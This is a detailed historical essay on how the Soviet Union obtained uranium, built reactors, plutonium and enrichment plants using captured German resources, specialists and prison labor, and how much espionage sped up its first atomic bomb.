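Russian uranium mining began at Tiuia-Muiun, in what is now Kyrgyzstan. A copper prospector took a rock sample there in 1899, and chemists found uranium in it, according to Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*. For decades the mine's operators wanted only the radium in the ore and treated the uranium as waste. The ore contained between 0.14 and 4.52 percent uranium oxide, so a ton of oxide required anywhere from 22 to more than 700 tons of ore. The mine closed in 1936 after the miners hit groundwater.

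Geologists found another deposit, Taboshar in Tajikistan, by tracing a radioactive rock in a museum collection back to its origin. It remained the richest known source in the Soviet Union for decades, although its ore was also poor. In 1940 the Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission, which soon stalled. The state would not pay for such expensive ore until somebody showed that it was useful, and the scientists could not show that without more uranium for experiments. By the end of the year they had 1.5 tons.

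The State Defense Committee reopened Taboshar during the war and ran a large search in 1943 and 1944, which found nothing new. Beria then persuaded the committee to hand the mines to the secret police, who put labor-camp prisoners to work in them. In the spring of 1945 the secret police counted 430 tons of ore. At Tiuia-Muiun's grades, that ore would have held between half a ton and 20 tons of oxide. Oleynikov (2000) notes in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that, by Kurchatov's count, his laboratory had only seven tons of oxide in May 1945, which is within this range.

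The Soviet Union had also tried to buy uranium from the United States. In 1943 it obtained 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds through Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid program. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, allowed the sale because a refusal would have hinted at the project. He also hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

### Buying up the world's uranium

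Groves did not intend to sell the Soviet Union enough uranium for a reactor. Through the Combined Development Trust, the United States and Britain bought up uranium abroad, most of it from the Belgian Congo. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Groves claimed about 90 percent in December 1945, but his figure also covered thorium, another possible nuclear fuel.

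Both figures are shares of the uranium known at the time. Before the war uranium had few uses besides making a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it, and most people assumed it was rare. The trust could buy the output of existing mines but could not stop another government from prospecting. Once governments were willing to pay for uranium, geologists found it in many kinds of rock.

American intelligence also underestimated Soviet uranium supplies. According to *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst who worked on the problem, a June 1947 report put them at 514 tons of oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground. The mines of East Germany alone eventually produced about 220,000 tons.

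The buying campaign still hurt the Soviet project in its first years, when it had no good mines of its own. According to Holloway, Soviet intelligence knew that the Americans were trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands, but this knowledge did not supply the project with ore.

### The barrels at Neustadt

Germany had wartime stocks of uranium, and American forces reached the largest one first. At the end of the war they moved into a part of Thuringia and Saxony that the Allies had assigned to the Soviet zone, and removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide. Groves also had American bombers attack a plant in the future Soviet zone at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, where the Auer company had made uranium metal for the German atomic project.

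The Soviet search party flew to Berlin on 3 May 1945, with Khariton and Kikoin dressed as secret police colonels. Oleynikov recounts that the two physicists searched for uranium on their own. At a former paint factory in the Berlin suburbs, a young bookkeeper pointed them to a building where someone had been experimenting with uranium. They learned from the factory's records that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons, but not where it had gone. A Rohes manager admitted that the uranium existed but refused to say more. Kikoin handed him over to military counterintelligence, and by the next morning he had said it was in Neustadt.

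About 20 German towns were named Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without finding the uranium. In the tenth, Neustadt-Glewe, they searched a tannery's warehouse and saw only barrels of lead, which the tannery used on its hides. The chief engineer mentioned that another firm had left some goods in the barrels alongside. Those barrels contained more than 100 tons of uranium oxide.

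Another Soviet team found nearly 100 tons at Oranienburg, where the bombing had wrecked the plant but not the stock. In 1946 Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of oxide and other uranium compounds. Oleynikov thinks this figure agrees with the two finds, but the amounts he gives for them add up to only about 200 tons. The rest probably came from smaller stocks.

Khariton later said Kurchatov thought this uranium had saved a year. Holloway takes this to mean a year on the first experimental reactor, while Oleynikov takes it to mean a year on the whole atomic project. The remark is secondhand, and Khariton had found much of the uranium himself.

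### Saxony and Jáchymov

Soviet geologists began searching the Erzgebirge, the mountains between Saxony and Czechoslovakia, in September 1945. Miners brought up the first tons of uranium the following April and produced 17.2 tons by the end of the year, according to the company history of Wismut, which still looks after the old mines. The Soviet government named the company after the German word for bismuth, which did not reveal that it mined uranium. Output in the Erzgebirge rose to 145 tons in 1947 and passed 1,000 tons a year by 1950, according to *Wismut region, Germany*, a campaign group's account.

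Jáchymov, on the Czechoslovak side of the mountains, had produced only 15 to 20 tons of oxide a year before the war. British intelligence learned that a ten-ton freight car of Jáchymov ore left for the Soviet Union every ten days in 1946, the CIA's Lowenhaupt recalls in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*. By September 1949 Soviet engineers were directing work at a newly opened mine near Prague, the third in Czechoslovakia, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Russian Demand* (1949).

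Wismut expanded mainly by adding workers. Labor offices listed 10,000 Wismut workers in December 1946, 46,000 a year later and 137,000 in June 1949. The company itself put its peak workforce at about 200,000, in 1950 and 1951. In 1947 it produced about three kilograms of uranium for each worker listed that December.

Many of these workers had no real choice. If a job seeker refused to go, the labor office could write the refusal in his record book, which kept him from getting other jobs and the better ration card. The secret police arrested doctors who declared too many men unfit. The miners sorted ore by hand and drilled without dust masks, although people in the region had long known of the lung disease that killed miners there. The state evicted local people to house the newcomers, many of whom still lived in barracks and tents.

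Other miners, especially refugees and returning soldiers, came voluntarily because Wismut offered higher pay and extra food. According to German labor records, by 1949 it had enough applicants to do without most of the compulsion. Yet that September the Otago Daily Times reported that the province of Mecklenburg had been ordered to find 20,000 more workers for the mines by the end of the year. Both accounts may be right, since the order does not show how many workers went against their will.

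### How far the German oxide went

The figures below show how little uranium the Soviet Union had before its troops reached Germany. Some are for ore and others for oxide or metal, so they cannot simply be added up.

| Date | Supply or requirement | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1940 | Uranium available to Soviet scientists | 1.5 |
| Spring 1945 | Ore held by the secret police | 430, mostly rock |
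| May 1945 | Oxide at Laboratory No. 2 | 7 |
| Mid-1945 | Oxide and other compounds from Germany | 300 |
| 1946 | Uranium from the Erzgebirge | 17.2 |
| December 1946 | Metal needed for F-1, the experimental reactor | 46 |
| 1947 | Uranium from the Erzgebirge | 145 |
| June 1948 | Metal needed for the first production reactor | 150 |
| 1950 | Uranium from the Erzgebirge | More than 1,000 |

Uranium oxide is about 85 percent uranium by weight, so 300 tons would make at most about 250 tons of metal, enough for both reactors. The barrels from Neustadt alone would have filled F-1 but not the production reactor.

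Without the German oxide, Kurchatov would have had to wait for ore from the mines. By the end of 1946 he could have obtained about 23 tons of metal from the Erzgebirge and his own small stock, half of what F-1 needed. Jáchymov and Central Asia might have supplied some of the rest, but the Soviet metal plant had no workshop for rich imported ore until the first half of 1947. It therefore seems plausible that F-1 would have been delayed by several months to a year, which supports Kurchatov's estimate as Holloway understands it.

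The delay to the production reactor might have been shorter. By the end of 1947 the Erzgebirge had yielded a total of 162 tons, nearly enough to load both reactors, but turning ore into metal took months. A late start for F-1 would also have left the engineers less time to learn from it.

Oleynikov goes much further and concludes that German resources saved up to five years. He counts the ore, equipment and scientists as well as the captured oxide, and he relies on an American forecast that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb. Five years is far too much for the oxide alone, but it is harder to rule out for all these resources together, because without the Saxon mines the Soviet Union would have depended on Jáchymov and its own poor deposits. Mellor points out that Soviet geologists found several more poor deposits by 1950, but no rich one until 1963.

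Wismut credits uranium from the Erzgebirge for the first Soviet bomb, while Oleynikov emphasizes captured uranium oxide. Both probably went into the production reactor, because the metal plant made its first uranium from captured oxide and began processing imported ore a year before the reactor started.

### Riehl and the uranium metal plant

To turn ore into reactor fuel, a mill first crushes the ore and separates out most of the rock. Chemists dissolve what remains, purify the uranium and recover it as an oxide. They then heat the oxide, or a fluoride made from it, with a more reactive metal such as calcium, which removes the oxygen or fluorine and leaves uranium metal. Finally, they melt the metal in a vacuum and cast it. Purity matters at every step because even minute amounts of elements such as boron can absorb enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction.

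The Soviet Union had made its first kilogram of uranium metal only in the autumn of 1944. Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of the Auer company, knew how to make it by the ton. He had been born in St. Petersburg and spoke fluent Russian. In May 1945 two Soviet physicists, Flerov and Lev Artsimovich, asked him to join them in Berlin for a few days of discussions, but he did not go home for ten years.

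Soviet troops stripped the Auer works of everything they could move and sent it to a former munitions plant at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, where Riehl set up production. The move was chaotic. A large vacuum furnace went to Siberia by mistake, and the secret police general Avraamy Zavenyagin had to send a cargo plane to fetch it.

Riehl had only 13 other German specialists with him at Elektrostal. They began with the process they had used in Germany, which purified uranium by crystallizing it repeatedly, but soon replaced it with a much faster method that used ether. Riehl had read about the ether method in the Russian translation of the Smyth Report. Two of his chemists, Günther Wirths and Herbert Thieme, worked out the details, and the equipment, which came from a ceramics factory in Thuringia, was ready by June 1946. The Smyth Report was public, but turning its brief account into a working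 process within months took experienced chemists.

A Soviet scientist then suggested making the metal from uranium tetrafluoride instead of oxide. He did not say where he had got the idea, and Riehl assumed it came from espionage. Other accounts trace it to experiments at a Soviet institute in 1944. The oxide method gave poor metal, while the fluoride melted cleanly and gave an excellent product. Elektrostal adopted the fluoride method as its main one in 1947.

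In November 1946, a month before F-1 started, the plant found nearly 100 times the permitted amount of boron in its uranium. Investigators blamed a batch of badly prepared graphite from a Moscow factory. Riehl had another explanation. He remembered that the Auer company had stored its oxide in a shed that had once held boric acid, and that Soviet officers had scraped up everything on the floor, including the dirt.

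The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* estimates that the Germans at Elektrostal probably sped up metal production by 6 to 12 months in 1946. The estimate may be too high because it drew on American interviews with Germans returning from the Soviet Union, who had seldom seen the results of Soviet teams working on the same problems. But the Soviet government also rated Riehl's work highly, and after the 1949 test it made him the only German Hero of Socialist Labor.

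These months cannot simply be added to the year that Kurchatov said the captured oxide saved, because Soviet chemists could have worked on the metal process while they waited for the mines to produce uranium. F-1 needed both the uranium and a way to purify it.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The metal plant also needed large amounts of calcium, which the Soviet Union did not produce. Starting in November 1945, Soviet planes carried it from a former I. G. Farben chemical works at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany. Elektrostal made its first calcium a year later, but the Soviet Union kept importing it until its own large plant opened in 1950.

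Western intelligence learned about the calcium in December 1946, when an engineer from Bitterfeld told the Americans in Berlin that the works was producing 500 kilograms a day. Lowenhaupt describes how American and British officers checked whether it could be for anything other than atomic work. By January they knew that the Soviet order was for 30 tons a month. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of fairly pure calcium, for radio tubes, and American industry used no more than five tons a year for all non-atomic purposes. The Soviet order also required the calcium to be distilled to remove traces of boron and other impurities. An agent then obtained papers for three rail cars of calcium sent to Elektrostal in July 1947, which confirmed that the town had a uranium factory.

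Thirty tons of calcium could make about 60 tons of uranium metal. At that rate the Bitterfeld works could have supported 720 tons of metal a year, about five times what the Erzgebirge yielded in 1947. The analysts therefore learned more from the calcium about Soviet plans than about current production. Even in 1949 they estimated that the stock of distilled calcium was enough for 1,500 tons of uranium, but that the Soviet Union probably had ore for only 850.

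The Americans tried to slow the work by blocking exports of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel, though Lowenhaupt doubts that anyone can say how much this achieved. In 1948 the British proposed having their agent at Bitterfeld slip boron into the calcium. The boron would be rich in boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, so a tiny amount would ruin the uranium without standing out in routine chemical tests. The Americans supplied the boron, but Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent refused to add the larger dose that undistilled calcium required. The Soviet Union tested its bomb before anyone used the boron.

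### Poor ore and the choice of plutonium

Poor ore meant more digging and milling, but it did not push the Soviet Union toward plutonium and away from enriched uranium. The grade of an ore is the share of uranium in the rock. It does not affect the share of uranium-235 in the uranium, which is about 0.7 percent whether the uranium comes from Tajikistan or the Congo. Once purified, uranium from poor ore works as well in an enrichment plant or a reactor as uranium from rich ore.

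A shortage of uranium could still have affected the choice between enrichment and plutonium production, since they need different amounts. A ton of natural uranium contains about seven kilograms of uranium-235. A plant that recovered half of it would need roughly 15 tons of uranium to produce 50 kilograms, about enough for a gun-type bomb. The first production reactor needed 150 tons before it could make any plutonium. Soviet planners who cared only about saving uranium would have had reason to prefer enrichment.

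Because enrichment was difficult, the Soviets used plutonium instead of enriched uranium for their first bomb. The captured oxide made this easier, because Kurchatov could fill a reactor before the new mines could supply enough uranium.

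## Building reactors, plutonium plants and enrichment plants

Soviet troops could take uranium oxide and the machinery of a metal works from Germany, but Germany had never built a plutonium reactor or a large enrichment plant for them to seize. Soviet engineers had to build their own, with help from the stolen papers and the Smyth Report.

### The experimental reactor

Kurchatov began with F-1, a small reactor at Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow that used uranium metal from Riehl's plant. The reactor was a stack of graphite blocks with pieces of uranium inside. A uranium-235 nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits, but they move too fast to split other nuclei efficiently. Collisions with the carbon in the graphite slow them down. The reaction continues only if at least one neutron from each split nucleus goes on to split another. Natural uranium leaves few neutrons to spare, so both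 the graphite and the uranium had to be almost free of boron, which absorbs neutrons.

Foreign information helped mainly with the choice of reactor. *Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) lists three types that Kurchatov's laboratory considered: heavy water, graphite with gas cooling, and graphite with water cooling. The Smyth Report confirmed that the American production reactors used graphite and water. Soviet industry had to make tons of graphite that was pure enough, and the project gave this job to Yefim Slavsky, a senior official in the aluminum industry, which used carbon electrodes in its smelters.

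The F-1 reactor started on 25 December 1946. Beria came to watch and was unimpressed. He asked whether that was all and how he could be sure the reactor was running, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

F-1 made only tiny amounts of plutonium, but physicists used it to check the purity of the uranium and graphite intended for the first production reactor. Chemists dissolved uranium from F-1 in an experimental workshop and practiced extracting the plutonium while the full-size plant was still under construction in the Urals.

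### The first production reactor

The production reactor, Reactor A, stood at Chelyabinsk-40, a closed city now called Ozersk. Planners had first chosen a site near the Ufa River, where the plant would have needed cooling towers. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Kurchatov warned Beria in November 1945 that steam from the towers would give the plant away. He wanted to build beside Lake Kyzyltash and cool the reactor with lake water. The main objection was that enemy pilots could use the lake as a landmark, but Kurchatov replied that this part of the Urals had many lakes of similar shape.

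Nikolai Dollezhal, the director of an institute for chemical machinery, joined the project in January 1946 and had an approved reactor design by July. Cochran and his co-authors write that the Soviets modeled their plutonium complex on Hanford, the American site in Washington State. The reactors at both sites used natural uranium, graphite and water. Hanford's operators pushed uranium through horizontal tubes, but Dollezhal stood his tubes upright so that the used uranium would drop into a pool below. He therefore had to work out much of the mechanical design himself.

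According to Diakov (2011), *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, the reactor had 1,149 vertical channels in 1,050 tons of graphite. All but 25 of the channels held uranium, 120 to 130 tons in total, though the figure in other accounts is 150. The uranium was in slugs, small cylinders in aluminum casings, with about 70 in each channel. Cooling water flowed past them inside an aluminum liner.

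Kurchatov was at the controls when the reactor first started, without cooling water, on the night of 7 June 1948. It reached its design power of 100 megawatts on 22 June.

The aluminum liners and casings soon began to corrode, the slugs swelled, and water leaked into the graphite, where it absorbed neutrons and weakened the reaction. After each leak the operators had to stop the reactor for up to ten hours to dry the graphite with air.

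The Smyth Report's warning about sealing uranium in metal did not include a suitable alloy or coating. No one in the Soviet Union had yet exposed aluminum to hot water and such intense radiation for months. Diakov writes that engineers later solved the corrosion problem by using better alloys and adding sodium dichromate to the water. Hanford had used it during the war. Either Soviet intelligence did not find out about this or nobody realized how important it was.

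The next three reactors, which the government ordered in September 1948, benefited from this experience. They had a leak detector in every channel, and their operators could replace a liner without stopping the reactor.

### The closure of 1949

By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the project's leaders decided to stop Reactor A and replace all the liners. The safest way to empty it was to drop the slugs into the pool and send them for processing. But the fall could damage their casings and make them unfit for reuse, and there was not enough fresh uranium for another full load.

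Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, writes that Beria, Kurchatov and two senior officials chose the more dangerous way, in which workers pulled the slugs out through the top of the reactor, sorted them by hand and saved the undamaged ones. The workers did this around the clock in six-hour shifts for 39 days. Slavsky, by then the reactor's chief engineer, recalled that thousands of prisoners took part and that Kurchatov himself inspected slugs in the hall above the open reactor. The aircraft industry supplied new liners with a protective coating.

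Medvedev says the workers removed 39,000 slugs and treats this as the entire load, but it was probably only about half. A slug with the dimensions Diakov gives would have weighed about 1.7 kilograms, so 39,000 would have weighed about 65 tons. Some of the other slugs may already have gone to the chemical plant, since operators normally removed fuel after about 100 days.

Holloway said in his interview that the Soviets had to close their first reactor for a year, but the closure was probably much shorter. Medvedev says the reactor stopped on 20 January 1949, and Diakov says it restarted 65 days later, on 26 March, although he also says the repair took about three months. Diakov estimates that the reactor produced 19 kilograms of plutonium in 1949, which would have taken at least 190 days of operation at about 100 grams a day. Holloway may have been thinking of the reactor's whole troubled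 first year.

### How long a first core takes

A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, which means one day of running at one megawatt. At 100 megawatts, Reactor A could make about 100 grams a day. The American plutonium bomb contained about six kilograms. If RDS-1 used the same amount, the reactor needed:

6,000 grams ÷ 100 grams a day = 60 days

In practice, producing enough plutonium for a bomb core took a little longer because the reactor kept stopping. According to Diakov, the reactor produced 16.5 kilograms in 1948, an average of about 86 grams a day from 22 June to the end of the year. At that rate, a core would take 70 days. A 65-day closure partway through would extend this to 135 days, about four and a half months.

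At that point the plutonium is still scattered through more than 100 tons of uranium. The operators left the slugs in the reactor for about 100 days so that each ton would contain more plutonium, then let them cool under water for 30 to 40 days while the most intense radioactivity died away.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Reactor A reaches full power | 22 June 1948 |
| Six kilograms of plutonium could have formed | 21 August 1948 |
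| First slugs could have completed 100 days | 30 September 1948 |
| First slugs could have finished cooling | Early November 1948 |
| Chemists actually produce the first plutonium metal | 16 April 1949 |

By Diakov's figures, the reactor had made enough plutonium for more than two cores before it closed. But according to Cochran and colleagues, when Stalin asked in the summer of 1949 whether there was enough for two weaker bombs, Khariton said this was impossible. Much of the plutonium was probably still in slugs or the chemical plant's solutions and waste. Most of the plutonium in RDS-1 had probably formed before the closure, because fresh slugs loaded in late March could not have completed the usual irradiation and cooling before August.

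### Extracting the plutonium

Each ton of uranium from the reactor contained only about 100 grams of plutonium, mixed with intensely radioactive fission products. At Plant B, the separation plant, workers dissolved the uranium slugs in nitric acid and extracted the plutonium through a series of chemical reactions.

Soviet chemists themselves developed much of the process for separating plutonium from irradiated uranium. The Radium Institute in Leningrad, under Vitaly Khlopin, devised a method based on acetate salts, while Hanford used bismuth phosphate. The chemists had very little plutonium to experiment with. In 1945 they made about a trillion atoms, less than a billionth of a gram, by exposing uranium to a neutron source for three months. Cyclotrons later supplied millionths of a gram. Khlopin reported on the chemistry in May 1946, and construction of Plant B began that summer, months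 before the F-1 reactor could provide irradiated uranium for trials.

Plant V purified the plutonium and turned it into metal under the direction of the metallurgist Andrei Bochvar. Secrecy complicated transfers between plants. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the purification shop, recalled that his staff packed plutonium paste into a box for the next plant without knowing how much was in it.

Beria was as hard to convince about the plutonium as he had been about the reactor. In a story Holloway tells, Beria asked the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov how he knew the metal was really plutonium. Aleksandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria said someone could have heated it. Aleksandrov suggested that Beria stay all night and see that it did not cool, and Beria walked off.

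### Radiation

Workers at Plant B received an average dose of 113 rem in 1951, about 30 times the limit in force when Medvedev wrote. A dose of about 100 rem in a short time can cause radiation sickness. Official records list 2,089 workers with radiation sickness from the years when the complex was starting production. These figures do not include prisoners or the soldiers who worked on construction, because nobody gave the prisoners dosimeters.

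Doctors revealed a few cases among prisoners. In 1951, Angelina Guskova, one of the first physicians at the complex, and a colleague treated 13 prisoners who had dug a trench in contaminated soil beside Plant B. Three had acute radiation sickness, and one of them had received a fatal dose.

Senior staff also took risks. A film badge of Kurchatov's, held in a museum in the city, recorded 42 roentgens (roughly 42 rem) in a single day. Medvedev blames the 1949 repair for Kurchatov's later poor health and his death in 1960 at 57, but this is hard to prove for any one person. Medvedev also says the repair undoubtedly claimed more victims than the Chernobyl cleanup, but he admits that the number is unknown, so this is only a guess.

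Plant B released liquid waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water, livestock and gardens. Official reports say that 28,000 people received high doses and 935 developed radiation sickness. The authorities moved about 8,000 people away, but according to Medvedev they waited until 1955 because warning the villagers would have exposed the secret plant.

### Why enriched uranium came later

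Kurchatov assigned work on enrichment by gaseous diffusion to Kikoin, by electromagnetic separation to Artsimovich, and by thermal diffusion, which uses a difference in temperature, to Aleksandrov. Soviet spies had supplied a good deal of information about gaseous diffusion, but the hardest problems were in the machinery, and Fuchs, the most important of the spies, was a theorist.

Diffusion plants use uranium hexafluoride gas. A molecule containing uranium-235 has a mass of 349 units, against 352 for one containing uranium-238. The speeds of the two molecules differ by the square root of the ratio of their masses:

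√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

At best, one pass through a porous barrier therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 0.43 percent. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for every 138 of uranium-238, while uranium enriched to 90 percent has nine for every one. The plant has to multiply the ratio by about 1,240:

ln 1,240 ÷ ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,660 stages

This is the minimum for an ideal plant that delivers no product. A working plant needs several thousand stages, each with barriers, a compressor and tight seals.

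Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture, oil and many metals, leaving solid deposits that clog the barriers. Even small losses of gas add up over many stages. If the gas passed straight through 1,660 stages and each stage lost 0.1 percent of it, less than a fifth would reach the end. Losses in a real plant are worse because the gas circulates many times. Stolen equations could help Kikoin calculate how many stages he needed, but his engineers still had to make thousands of compressors that did not leak.

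The first diffusion plant, D-1, occupied an unfinished aircraft-industry building at Sverdlovsk-44, a closed city now called Novouralsk. It began operating in November 1949, nearly three months after the RDS-1 test, according to Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011). At first it could enrich uranium only to 75 percent, at a rate of about 178 grams a day. Even running steadily at that rate, it would have needed more than nine months to produce 50 kilograms.

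Another plant, SU-20, then had to enrich the uranium to 90 percent by electromagnetic separation. This method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply.

Podvig's date may be consistent with Holloway's statement that the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, because filling thousands of stages and building up the enrichment from one to the next takes a long time. The engineers at D-1 also had to overcome gas losses. Once they had working machines, they expanded quickly. By 1957 the plants at Sverdlovsk-44 produced about 100 times as much as D-1 had in 1950.

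### The German enrichment specialists

Most of the German enrichment specialists worked at two institutes near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with a private laboratory in Berlin, headed one, and Soviet troops shipped his equipment to it. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics who had separated neon isotopes by diffusion in 1932, headed the other. Max Steenbeck, a physicist from the electrical company Siemens, worked at Ardenne's institute.

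Hertz's group studied gaseous diffusion, including how to keep a long chain of stages stable. Ardenne concentrated on electromagnetic separation, while Peter Thiessen, a chemist at the same institute, led work on diffusion barriers. In 1949, when D-1 was falling far short of the planned enrichment, Soviet officials called in six German scientists, including Hertz and Thiessen, to advise. The Soviet government awarded Hertz a Stalin Prize in 1951, which suggests that it valued his contribution, but the Germans' share of the solution is hard to separate from that of Kikoin's engineers. None of this work could have supplied material for RDS-1.

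Steenbeck's group worked on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder in which the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Steenbeck and the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe developed a light rotor that turned on a thin needle with very little friction. The centrifuge took even longer to reach production. Podvig dates the first pilot plant, with about 2,400 centrifuges, to 1957, and the first full-scale plant to 1964. By the early 1990s centrifuges had replaced all the Soviet diffusion machines, so the German research that came too late for the early bombs may have had the greatest long-term effect.

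The Soviet authorities expected most of these specialists to go home eventually and talk to Western intelligence. Bukharin writes that the authorities therefore kept them away from direct work on weapons and imposed a two-year cooling-off period before they left. Even so, the specialists gave the West much of its first information about Soviet nuclear sites and scientists.

### Builders, soldiers and prisoners

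Holloway counts more than 600,000 people in the program in 1951. About a third of them worked in construction, roughly twice as many as in the weapons laboratory and the plants.

Beria's police ran both the construction and the labor camps, so he could move builders to a new site by order. The first 10,000 prisoners reached Chelyabinsk-40 in July 1946. Bukharin and Medvedev give these figures for the main sites:

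| Site | Purpose | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk-40 | Plutonium production | 20,376 at the end of 1947 |
| Sarov | Bomb design | About 10,000 at the end of 1947 |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | Uranium enrichment | About 10,000 in 1949; over 18,000 in 1950–51 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Later plutonium reactors | Over 27,000 in 1953 |

An undated CIA summary gave a much higher figure of 70,000 prisoners who built Chelyabinsk-40. Medvedev's figure is more plausible as the number of prisoners there at any one time, since he puts the whole construction force in 1948, including soldiers, at 45,000. The CIA figure may include everyone who passed through the camps.

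In 1950 about 100,000 prisoners were in camps that supported nuclear construction. If nearly all of them were builders, they made up almost half of the construction workforce. The comparison is rough because Holloway's workforce figures are for 1951.

Many of the soldiers had also been in camps, as prisoners of war or forced laborers in Germany, and the Soviet authorities did not trust them. Anatoly Osipov, who served in one of the construction units, recalled that the army sorted them by who had liberated them and gave the worst food, clothing and barracks to men freed by the Americans.

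Prisoners who finished their sentences knew where the plants were, so the authorities often sent them to remote regions instead of letting them go home. I. P. Samokhvalov, arrested at 15 for "anti-Sovietism" and sentenced to five years, helped build Chelyabinsk-40 and was formally released there. In September 1949, within weeks of the first bomb test, guards put him on a cattle train to the Pacific coast, where he was shipped to Magadan, in the far northeast, to work in a mine.

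## How many years espionage saved on the first Soviet bomb

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved on RDS-1, the first Soviet bomb, fall between one and three years, although some historians doubt that it saved much time. The estimates are hard to compare because one covers only Klaus Fuchs, while another covers four men and the whole Soviet atomic program. Nearly all of them are based on judgment rather than calculation.

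### American estimates after Fuchs's confession

Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work on the bomb by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Dean based his argument on how much Fuchs knew, saying that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it." That is a good reason to think Fuchs could have helped a great deal, but Dean could hardly have known which of Fuchs's papers the Soviet designers had used.

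Five months later, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, concluded that Fuchs, David Greenglass, Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo had advanced the Soviet program by "18 months as a minimum." Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on a Canadian reactor, had disappeared into the Soviet Union with his family in September 1950.

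The staff arrived at 18 months by imagining the reverse case. If the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned from spies by the end of 1945, they wrote, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. Their example was uranium enrichment. The Americans had built three plants using different processes, and only gaseous diffusion, which Fuchs knew well, had proved worth keeping.

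This comparison probably exaggerates how much the spies helped with RDS-1. Americans who received such papers early in the war would have learned that a bomb would work, which Soviet leaders could learn from Hiroshima. They would also have learned a good deal about production plants, which Soviet engineers could read about in the Smyth Report. The enrichment example has little to do with RDS-1, which had a plutonium core. Pontecorvo fled a year after the RDS-1 test, so his flight could not have helped, and the staff admitted that he might not have passed on anything before then. However, the staff left out Theodore Hall, the second physicist who described the plutonium bomb to Moscow.

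### Soviet scientists against Soviet spies

Khariton, the chief designer of RDS-1, gave one of the highest estimates, although he had good reason to play down the spies' contribution. At 89, he said the stolen plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years" (Higgins, *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*).

Khariton may have been thinking of RDS-2, the Soviet design that KB-11 tested two years after RDS-1. But work on RDS-1, a copy of the American bomb, had both slowed and informed that design, so the date of the RDS-2 test is a poor guide to when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without espionage.

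In the early 1990s, Khariton argued with retired intelligence officers over who deserved credit for the bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the claim that spies, not physicists, were responsible for it. According to *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), they pointed to what Soviet nuclear physicists had achieved before 1941. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), published in the same journal as their article, took no side but drew on unpublished material from Vladimir Barkovsky, a Russian intelligence colonel.

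Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run the translation of the stolen papers, made the boldest claim about espionage's contribution. According to Down To Earth's *Chill blast*, his memoir *Special Tasks* credited the bomb to intelligence alone and named Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard as sources. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists, investigated his charges and found them wholly unsubstantiated. For example, Sudoplatov claimed that Szilard had reported on his work at Los Alamos, but Szilard never worked there or on bomb design.

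Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service did not support Sudoplatov either. According to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, the service's first deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, said that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it, and that Soviet physicists had done most of the work. His statement is fairly good evidence because the service would have gained prestige by claiming more credit for espionage.

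The argument over credit has continued. Zhang, in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, judges that foreign experience, which reached Moscow mainly through intelligence, was as essential as the efforts of Soviet scientists. Chernyshev (2025), in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*, includes a section on intelligence but presents RDS-1 as having dispelled a myth of Russian backwardness. Neither judgment shows how many years espionage saved, because a contribution can be essential without saving time. RDS-1 needed detonators, for example, but being given them would not necessarily have brought the test forward.

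### Holloway's date and the historians' doubts

David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. By that estimate, espionage saved between 16 months and more than three years, counting from the first Soviet test in August 1949. He points to the country's strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and its competent engineers. In an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he said these people could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly.

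In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin suggests that checking the stolen data may have taken as much time as the data saved. The papers were a random selection, in English and often out of date. Gordin said in a talk about the book that none of the drawings had a scale, so Soviet engineers could not tell from them how big the factories should be. Beria set up parallel laboratories to check everything repeatedly. Gordin believes that without spies the Soviet Union would probably have needed "not much longer," because so much information was public, but he grants that the spies removed a great deal of uncertainty.

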